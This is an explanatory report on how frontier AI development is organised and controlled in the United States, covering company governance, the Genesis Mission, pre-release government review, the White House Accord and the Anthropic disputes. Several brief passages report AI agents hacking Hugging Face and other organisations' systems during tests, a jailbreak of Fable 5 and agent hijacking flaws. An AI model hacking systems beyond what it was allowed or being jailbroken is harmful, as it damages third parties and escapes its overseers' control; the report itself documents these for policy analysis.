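# Private companies, public-private partnerships and national projects: how the United States and China organise frontier AI development

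## What forms can a frontier AI effort take?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Private companies do most of that work today, chiefly in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) and China (Alibaba and several rivals). As the models have become useful for hacking, intelligence and military planning, a debate has grown over whether companies should keep building them alone. Proposals range from tighter supervision, to public-private partnerships in which a state and companies share the work and the decisions, to a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb in the Second World War.

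Nationalisation strictly means transferring ownership of a company to the state, but writers also use the word for contracts, inspections and limits on sales. This section therefore begins with what a developer (any organisation that trains frontier models) needs, and what a government might want from it.

### What a developer needs, and why the weights matter

A developer needs large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house them, electricity, training data, researchers who can turn all this into a working model, and enough money to cover the costs until revenue arrives. The chips and data centres together are usually called compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), written in September 2024, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. By its estimate, another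 increase of that size by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips of the H100 class (Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time of writing), five gigawatts of power (as much as a city of a million people uses), and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment.

Those projections are two years old. They assume that more compute will keep producing better models, and Belfield grants that his case weakens if scaling stalls or better algorithms make giant data centres unnecessary. If the assumption holds, only the largest companies, their partners and rich states can compete, which rules out universities, open-source groups and ordinary start-ups. Many steps in the supply chain also have only one to three firms worldwide, which gives a government a few obvious places to apply pressure.

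A government could fund frontier AI itself, but the US government has mostly left this to private investors. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an estimate that private firms invest roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, a public programme that supplies researchers with AI resources. This ratio exaggerates the overall gap between private and public funding because it compares a whole industry with one small programme. Still, federal spending on non-defence AI research has also been only about a tenth of the $32 billion a year that a national commission wanted it to reach by 2026.

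All this spending produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that weights, unlike a nuclear capability, can travel around the world within hours. A company that sells access over the internet can cut off a customer, but nobody can recall a copy of the weights. This difference also matters to countries with no frontier developer of their own, because they depend on models that another government may decide to withhold. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) examines that danger.

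The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights. According to Belfield, no company had reached even the third level in 2024, at which a developer could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Stopping the intelligence service of a major state requires the fifth level, and he expected companies to need help from their own government's agencies to reach it.

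Governments have reasons besides theft to care about frontier AI. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI lists cyber offence, biological misuse and AI autonomy among the concerns raised by products like its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* adds that the leading laboratories understand the technology better than their regulators do, so a government may be unprepared when a new capability arrives. A government may also want the capability for itself. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) describes how Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public and gave it to selected technology companies and operators of critical software, while press reports said the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

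### Four questions and six forms

Frontier AI efforts can differ in who owns the organisation, who pays for it, who decides whether to train a model and whether to release it, and who can use or copy the weights.

Ownership does not settle the other three, though people often treat it as if it did. A better test of whether a government leads a project is the definition in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting exercise that Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The definition does not mention who owns the company, and it counts a project as government-led only if the government both decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model, so that it can deploy its copy as it sees fit.

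Two hypothetical projects fall just short of being government-led. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run and may halt it, but never does. The government gets no copy of the model, and the company deploys it as it likes. In the second, a law requires any company that trains a militarily important model to give the government a copy, but officials have no say during training. A project that combined the two arrangements could count as government-led.

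The table applies the four questions to six forms. It describes the pure case of each, and real developers mix them.

| Form | Who owns it? | Who pays? | Who decides on training and release? | Who can use or copy the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated private company | Private shareholders | Investors and customers | The company | The company, and anyone it chooses to give them to |
| Private company under state supervision | Private shareholders | Investors and customers, sometimes with subsidies | The company, within limits; the state can delay, attach conditions or forbid | The company; the state may get early access and may restrict other users |
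| Government contractor | Private shareholders | The state, for the model it orders | The state decides whether the project goes ahead; the company does the training | Whoever the contract names, often both sides |
| Joint venture or consortium | The members, jointly or each for its own part | The members, with or without a large state share | A joint board or a lead agency | The members, on agreed terms |
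| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | The state | The state | A ministry sets the task; the contractor manages the work | The state, and the contractor's staff under its rules |
| Government agency | The state | The state | Officials | The state, unless it shares them |

A company that sells an existing model to the army is still an ordinary supplier. It becomes a contractor, as the table defines the term, when the state orders the model and decides whether work on it starts or stops. Both state-owned forms exist in American science. The Navy owns and runs the Naval Research Laboratory, whereas the Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a private partner operates it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney count both as government laboratories.

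The table has no row for nationalisation because it moves a project from one row to another, from a private company to a government laboratory. Under compulsion, the state uses a legal power to make an unwilling company build a model. The company stays in private hands, and the arrangement resembles a contract that it could not refuse.

*The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) instead compares governments by how they build public AI. One of its four categories, "State-Corporate Fusion", covers states that are large players in private markets through investment funds and state-owned enterprises. This category can overlap with any of the first four forms in the table, because a state fund can hold shares in those companies alongside private investors.

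The workshop asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts to suppose that an AI system able to speed up research on AI algorithms tenfold first appears in the United States by 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would have built it, made up of 14% for a consortium, 9% for a single willing contractor, 4% for a government laboratory, 4% for nationalisation and 3% for legal compulsion. The total deserves little weight because there were only eleven participants and their average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. The ranking is more informative. Participants thought a government that took charge would be more likely to coordinate or hire companies than to seize one, partly because it would want the widest pool of private talent.

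### Control one step at a time

That preference is central to the argument Cheng and Katzke made in *Soft Nationalization* in August 2024. They were answering Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted that Washington would gather frontier research into a single state-led effort. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the American government would want more control, because private American laboratories lead the field, their work will affect the balance of military power, and the government has long treated its own superiority as a top national priority. But they disagreed with Aschenbrenner about what form that control would take.

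They argue that a full government takeover would remove the competition and commercial incentives that gave the country its lead. It would also be extremely hard to carry out, because Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars, with AI laboratories integrated into the rest of their business, and Nvidia was worth three trillion. They also consider a takeover unnecessary, because a government can get most of what it wants from a company without owning it.

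So they expected Washington to add controls one at a time, as circumstances seemed to require, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They called this process soft nationalisation and sketched thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from mild to severe. Oversight, for instance, might begin with monitoring, move on to inspections and end with officials stationed permanently inside the laboratory. Limits on development might range from a duty to report large training runs to a ban. The government buys a company outright only in the most extreme of their three scenarios, in which an AI tool in 2035 makes it easy to design viruses of unprecedented lethality.

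The term "soft nationalisation" is too broad because it includes mild forms of government involvement. Many industries have inspectors and government contracts without anyone calling them half-nationalised. Readers raised this point when the piece appeared and got agreement that many of the individual measures, especially monitoring and oversight, do not deserve the name. It is better to reserve the term for the cumulative growth of government control and to refer to individual measures, such as reporting rules, by their specific names.

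The argument has done fairly well as a forecast. An essay in the Cairo Review describes an executive order of June 2026 that declined to license frontier models but set up a voluntary 30-day channel for officials to examine them before release. The essay predicts that government involvement will now grow in similar steps, from visibility to conditional permission to integration with defence work, with seizure reserved for a crisis. Barnett and Scher (2025) expect the same trend, though their hopes are quite different. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they want the world to be able to halt frontier development altogether, and they see no credible way for today's light-touch arrangement to last once AI matters strategically.

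The weaker part of Cheng and Katzke's account is its orderly sequence, with ownership as a last resort. Governments improvise, and they may consider partial ownership long before they exhaust the other levers. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that President Trump was already talking in June 2026 about making the public partners in AI companies. This doesn't refute Cheng and Katzke, who listed minority shareholdings among their levers, but it does mean that "ownership as a last resort" has to refer to a controlling stake. A takeover is also plausible enough to consider. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of the US government taking control of an American AI company or project before 2029 at 20% (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025).

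### When the owner does not decide

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows that a company can own a frontier model without fully controlling access to it. Fable 5 was the version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model meant for the public, and Anthropic had judged it ready for release. According to The Cairo Review, the American government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because officials believed they had learned of a way around its safeguards. They gave no specifics, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Much of the record is still classified or in dispute.

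The restriction changed the answer to only one of the four questions. Private shareholders still owned Anthropic, investors and customers still funded it, and the company kept its weights. But for a time it did not hold release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model is available. That power did not clearly pass to any one official either. Amazon, whose cloud service carries Anthropic's models, had reportedly first alerted the government, and several agencies seem to have worked out the response as they went. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes the general point that no single organisation controls the whole chain from model and compute to deployment, so the question of who decides may have several answers at once.

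A government's stake in an AI company can also differ from its control over it. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that leading AI companies give American sovereign funds 5% of their equity. How much control this would give the state depends on the votes attached to the shares. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines a company whose share classes all participate in profits but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. If 95 of its 100 shares have one vote each and the other five have 1,000 each, the holder of those five has about 98% of the votes. If the five shares have one vote each and the other 95 have 1,000 each, the 5% holder has almost no say. Bostrom notes that the host government can block a product by law even if it owns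 no shares.

At the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all private companies under state supervision. Anthropic stays in this category even after its stock-market listing, which Zvi's *AI #195* dated to 19 November. Alibaba and the other leading Chinese developers formally belong to the same category, but the Chinese state has many more ways of directing them. Where they publish their weights, anyone with enough compute can run the model. No publicly known frontier developer fits either of the state-owned rows in the table, and Bostrom found none in 2025. The American government's Genesis Mission joins seventeen national laboratories, but the Hamiltonian Journal describes it as a platform for scientific discovery with no mechanism for bringing in the companies' capacity to scale.

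## How is frontier AI organised in the United States now?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI train most of the frontier models in the United States. The federal government deals with them through agreements, programmes and committees, which have grown quickly in number since late 2025. The companies take part in almost all of these by choice. Who controls each company therefore matters, because those people can decide to stop keeping its voluntary commitments.

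### Who can overrule management?

| Developer | Legal form | Who stands above management |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, with a stock-market listing in November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the directors |
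| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet | Alphabet's board, and above it the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold about half the votes |
| Meta | Listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, who is also chief executive |
| xAI | Part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026 | Elon Musk, who is also chief executive |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, directors have to balance that purpose against shareholders' returns. Only shareholders can sue if the directors neglect it, and they need 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth, if that is less). Directors can therefore put safety ahead of profit, but the law puts very little pressure on them to do it. Any restraint has to come mostly from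 whoever picks the directors.

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through its right to appoint and remove every company director. This right is separate from its shareholding, which was about 26% after the company reorganised in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, a power that Delaware's attorney general cited in agreeing not to oppose the reorganisation. The weak point is that nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so they were mostly overseeing themselves.

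OpenAI's non-profit board has had one real test of its power over the company, in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not make the dismissal last without losing the company.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, the number they elect would grow in steps to a majority of the board. The plan also allows a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust's security depends partly on who holds the votes after the 2026 listing.

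The other three companies, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, are simpler. Their founders hold shares with extra votes, much like those in Bostrom's example. Page and Brin could together replace Alphabet's board. Zuckerberg and Musk control both the management and the votes, so nobody inside Meta or xAI can overrule them. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has no independent standing. It spent years negotiating for more legal autonomy until Google ended the talks in 2021. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis has since stepped down as chief executive (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, August 2026).

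### Stargate

Companies run Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, which can make it look like a government project. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle stood beside him. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment fund MGX provided the first equity. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

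The American government put no money into Stargate and took no shares in it. Trump offered to help with electricity supply, which is useful but gives him no say over what OpenAI trains. The government doesn't get a copy of the models either, so Stargate fails both parts of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test for a government-led project. The only state money among its founders came from the government of Abu Dhabi, which backs MGX.

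### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing the United States has to a national AI project. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science, and the Department of Energy leads it. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that links supercomputers, experimental facilities, datasets and AI systems. The mission's goals have since grown to include doubling the productivity of American research and development.

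About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Industry has committed another $2.5 billion, mostly in kind, as computing time, access to models, and tokens (the units by which companies meter model use). Nearly all of the industry commitment seems to come from a pledge by 11 companies that the White House announced on 8 October 2026. According to Wilkinson's (2026) *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, Nvidia pledged $1 billion, the chip-maker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, with Anthropic and Google also contributing.

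Those sums may overstate what the companies are giving up. A company sets the price of its own credits, and honouring them may cost it much less than their stated value. A laboratory that builds its research around a donated model may also become a paying customer later.

In return, the companies can take part in publicly funded research. The department required large teams applying to a $293 million funding round to include a private partner, and Wilkinson reports that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits in the first 278 awards. Companies can also join the Genesis Mission Consortium, a body for joint work that grew from about 40 members in July to about 70 by late November. The research awards are legal agreements between the department and each team, while the pledges of credits are looser. Neither gives officials any control over how a company trains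 its own models.

Almost certainly, none of this money has gone to training frontier models so far. By 8 October the department had 297 projects in its first-year group, including 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the larger projects. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of its experimental fusion device. Fermilab, a physics laboratory, will use AI to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold. A team at the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that it can train models for engineering crops and microbes. Some of these projects involve training models, but these are specialised scientific ones, and $13 million would cover only a small part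 of the cost of a general-purpose frontier model.

The department launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026, so it may take a larger part in building models later. The consortium now brings in some of the companies' capacity, which makes the Hamiltonian Journal's complaint that the mission has no way of doing so only half right. But the companies' computing power goes to scientists, and none of it helps the government train its own frontier model.

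Congress has also been unwilling to provide all the money the White House wants. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office in the 2027 financial year, but both chambers refused to create a separate budget for it. The Senate's appropriations committee proposed capping Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. The department is running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told FedScoop that money was limiting what it could achieve, but that it had support in both parties.

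The two figures may not cover quite the same work, so they don't show exactly how much Congress wanted to cut. Still, Genesis is struggling to get $1.2 billion, even though it has a popular purpose and partners all over the country. A project to train frontier models would need far more than that every year.

### Testing before release

The government examines some frontier models before their public release. The oldest channel for this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when the centre was called the AI Safety Institute. Developers provide access before and after release, and get free help from specialists who can draw on expertise elsewhere in government.

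In 2025 the centre's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and showed that an attacker could combine them to take control of a session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But the agreements are voluntary, and the centre has no power to stop a release if a developer chooses to ignore a problem the testers find.

Trump brought the security agencies further into this process on 2 June 2026 with the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency were among those with 60 days to act on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Officials had to create a classified set of tests for a model's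 hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify.

A developer can then take three voluntary steps, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. It can ask the government whether its model is covered. It can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who receive early access partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

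The 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the public release, as news reports often say. If the public release follows a few weeks after the release to partners, the government will have seen the model well over a month before the public does. The limit was a compromise. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

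The government therefore gets early access to a model and some influence over who else gets it. The benefit to the developer is less clear. It may learn early what worries officials, which could prevent an unpleasant surprise after launch. But officials will share their results only "as appropriate", and WSGR Data Advisor (2026), another law firm's publication, points out that the order sets no deadline for them to respond. The firm also thinks developers will have little chance of challenging the label, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard for applying it.

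None of this formally binds developers. A clause in the order rules out interpreting it as authorising compulsory licensing or clearance. It is harder to judge whether developers are free to decline in practice, because the government has not published the detailed framework.

Officials presented the framework at the White House in early August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others. Nolan reported some of its contents, drawing on press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. It applies to closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but her source said officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national-security risk". Officials want to review models that are nearly ready to launch. A mixed group of officials, rather than a single agency, will run the review.

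Axios, an American news outlet, reported that the company's own employees would have limited access to the model while the government examined it. Developers use unreleased models in their own work, so 30 days of restricted access could slow them down. The restriction would also address accidents that happen before release, which a review concerned only with public release would miss. The OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were partly running on an unreleased model.

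The apparent omission of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is harder to defend, because a review before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open models worry American officials a great deal, would never go through a voluntary American review, but some American developers publish weights too. These developers disagree about whether the omission helps them. They face fewer obstacles, but customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

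Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objects that rules cannot protect the public if only the companies have read them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to do the work openly. She is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put the work under civilian leadership.

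The complaint about secrecy seems clearly right. Thierer's charge of licensing is more debatable, and would be more convincing with a case in which officials punished a developer for skipping the review. However, the Fable 5 dispute showed developers in the same month that the government could interrupt access to a model without a licensing system, so they may not feel entirely free to refuse a review.

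### The White House Accord

By September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six company leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The same day, Trump ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is why the term appears in the names of later programmes.

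IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* goes through the four layers of control that the companies promised:

1. Internal controls on what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and hacking that nobody asked for.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed.
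3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives the reports of both and makes sure that someone acts on them.

None of the four layers involves the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no official auditor or common testing method, and leaves the companies to agree on standards at regular meetings. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, while Trump called it morally binding. The text leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators will later turn the steps into law.

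The companies made a public promise and got the president's signature beside theirs, at a time when others were asking for compulsory rules. The government got safeguards that it doesn't have to design or pay for. The promise might still acquire some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can pursue a company that misleads customers about its practices. But it is unclear whether anyone would bring such a case over a phrase as loose as "robust internal controls".

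Company ownership matters again in the fourth layer. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial interest can choose most of the directors who might sit on the committee. At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling shareholder can replace any director. A committee there can be independent in the usual sense, with no members from management, and still be unable to resist a chief executive determined to release a model. The same clause could therefore be a serious check at one signatory but mostly advisory at another.

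### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The force builds nothing itself, but coordinates federal policy and talks to companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators.

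Its first product will be a report to Trump, due within 120 days, or by the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* relays accounts of a charter that requires the report to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do.

One proposal would examine whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a duty would be compulsory, whereas companies can decline the testing agreements, the June review and the accord. For now, the proposal is only to study the question in a report, and Clayton has said that he expects rules to develop through dialogue, citing the way financial regulators manage risk.

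Trahan objected that the force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan's point applies to most of what Washington has set up since 2025, because a later president could dissolve the force or revoke the June order without anyone's approval. Clayton's appointment may matter more than the report. According to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*, American intelligence agencies had been asking for a bigger role in evaluating models, and the NSA already decides which models the June order covers. The security agencies now have a central place in both bodies, whereas the Commerce Department's civilian testers once did most of this work.

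### "National champions"

On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. The term usually means a company that a government favours at home so that it can compete abroad, but the American plan is narrower and concerns exports.

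It appears to belong to a programme that was already running. In April the International Trade Administration, part of the Commerce Department, invited groups of companies to assemble complete packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications for foreign buyers (*American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, 2026). The agency counted 78 applications in July (International Trade Administration, 2026). On 16 November, the day after the Journal's story, the department approved 33 groups with 19 lead companies among them, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*.

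It is not settled whether those groups are the "champions". Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* treats the label as part of the export programme and cites the Commerce Department's website for its benefits. *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome, reported the approved groups on 17 November but described the champions list as still to come.

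The companies put together a package that meets the department's terms and passes a national security and foreign policy review. In return, they get help from American officials abroad, priority access to federal loans and faster decisions on export licences. They do not get a contract and still have to find the customer. The reported terms do not affect which models a company may train or when it may release them.

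The export licence is the only compulsory part of this. ITHome also reported that in the same week the Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to foreign data centres that might supply large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The rule extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A company that wants to sell there now has a stronger reason to join a voluntary programme that offers to speed up the licence paperwork.

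## What powers could Washington use to take control of a private developer?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could in principle decline most of what Washington has asked of them since 2025. If one refused, the government could use legal powers that range from demanding information to taking over the company. In 2026 it used two of these powers against Anthropic and threatened to use a third.

### Reporting duties and procurement terms

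The mildest power is to require developers to tell the government what they are building. President Biden used it in 2023 through an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards defence needs. Developers of powerful models had to share safety-test results and information about large compute clusters, according to The Cairo Review. Officials can learn about a dangerous model this way, but the requirement gives them no power to stop it. If the requirement rests only on an executive order, a president can also revoke it, as Trump did in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rules.

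Procurement gives the government more leverage, because officials can write conditions into a contract and refuse to buy from any company that rejects them. This leverage depends on how badly the company needs the money. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company raised $65 billion in a single funding round in 2026, more than 300 times as much.

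The government can increase pressure on a supplier by declaring it a "supply-chain risk", which bars the military and its contractors from using its products in defence work. The label usually reflects concern about sabotage or spying. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Anthropic was the first American business to receive it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

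The military was already using Anthropic's Claude models, including in classified settings, when the two sides began to negotiate new terms. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful military operation, and Anthropic argued that a developer may decide what its own model is safe to do.

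In February 2026, according to press reports at the time, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act against it if it did not agree to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude is too risky for the military to use, while invoking the Act implies that the military needs it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Hegseth then made the designation, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models.

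The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found one of the designations unlawful. She wrote that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no basis for thinking the company would sabotage its own model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which appears to reprint an ABC News report.

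On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the legal test is what a supplier does, not why. Its central finding was that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the military considered necessary (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think a contractor's open and honest restrictions legally counted as a supply-chain risk. The panel delayed the effect of its decision, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

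The two rulings can both stand because the laws differ. The law at issue in San Francisco concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law at issue in Washington covers manipulation by "any person", which makes motive much less important. The Washington ruling could reach well beyond Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Any of them could face the same argument if it disagreed with the Pentagon over what those refusals should cover. However, the evidence against Anthropic included its unresolved contract dispute, and a court might not accept refusals alone as sufficient evidence.

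The designation achieved little as a way of controlling a developer. Anthropic lost its defence customers, but the designation could not make the company change Claude, and the Pentagon ended up with no access at all to the model it had wanted. It may have worked better as a warning to other suppliers.

### Export controls and the suspension of Fable 5

Export controls reach further, because they can cut a company off from customers who have nothing to do with the government. The Commerce Department can send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls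 Directive"*. The controls also apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen legally counts as an export to that person's home country.

Relations between Anthropic and the security agencies were already poor when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. But the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

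Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against misuse than the restricted Mythos 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the government several times before the launch and that nobody objected. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

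Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of other laboratories' models. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Axios, at least five other companies called officials with concerns that evening or the next morning.

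On Friday 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was. The company explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Both models were offline by 10 pm.

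Trump approved the decision but worried that it might slow innovation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in BeInCrypto's *Amazon Warning Triggered Anthropic's Shutdown of Claude Fable and Mythos Models*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licences but did not formally review this letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also denied acting on a phone call and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

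The two sides never agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. It later had other models attempt the one demonstration of an actual exploit, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them succeeded, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

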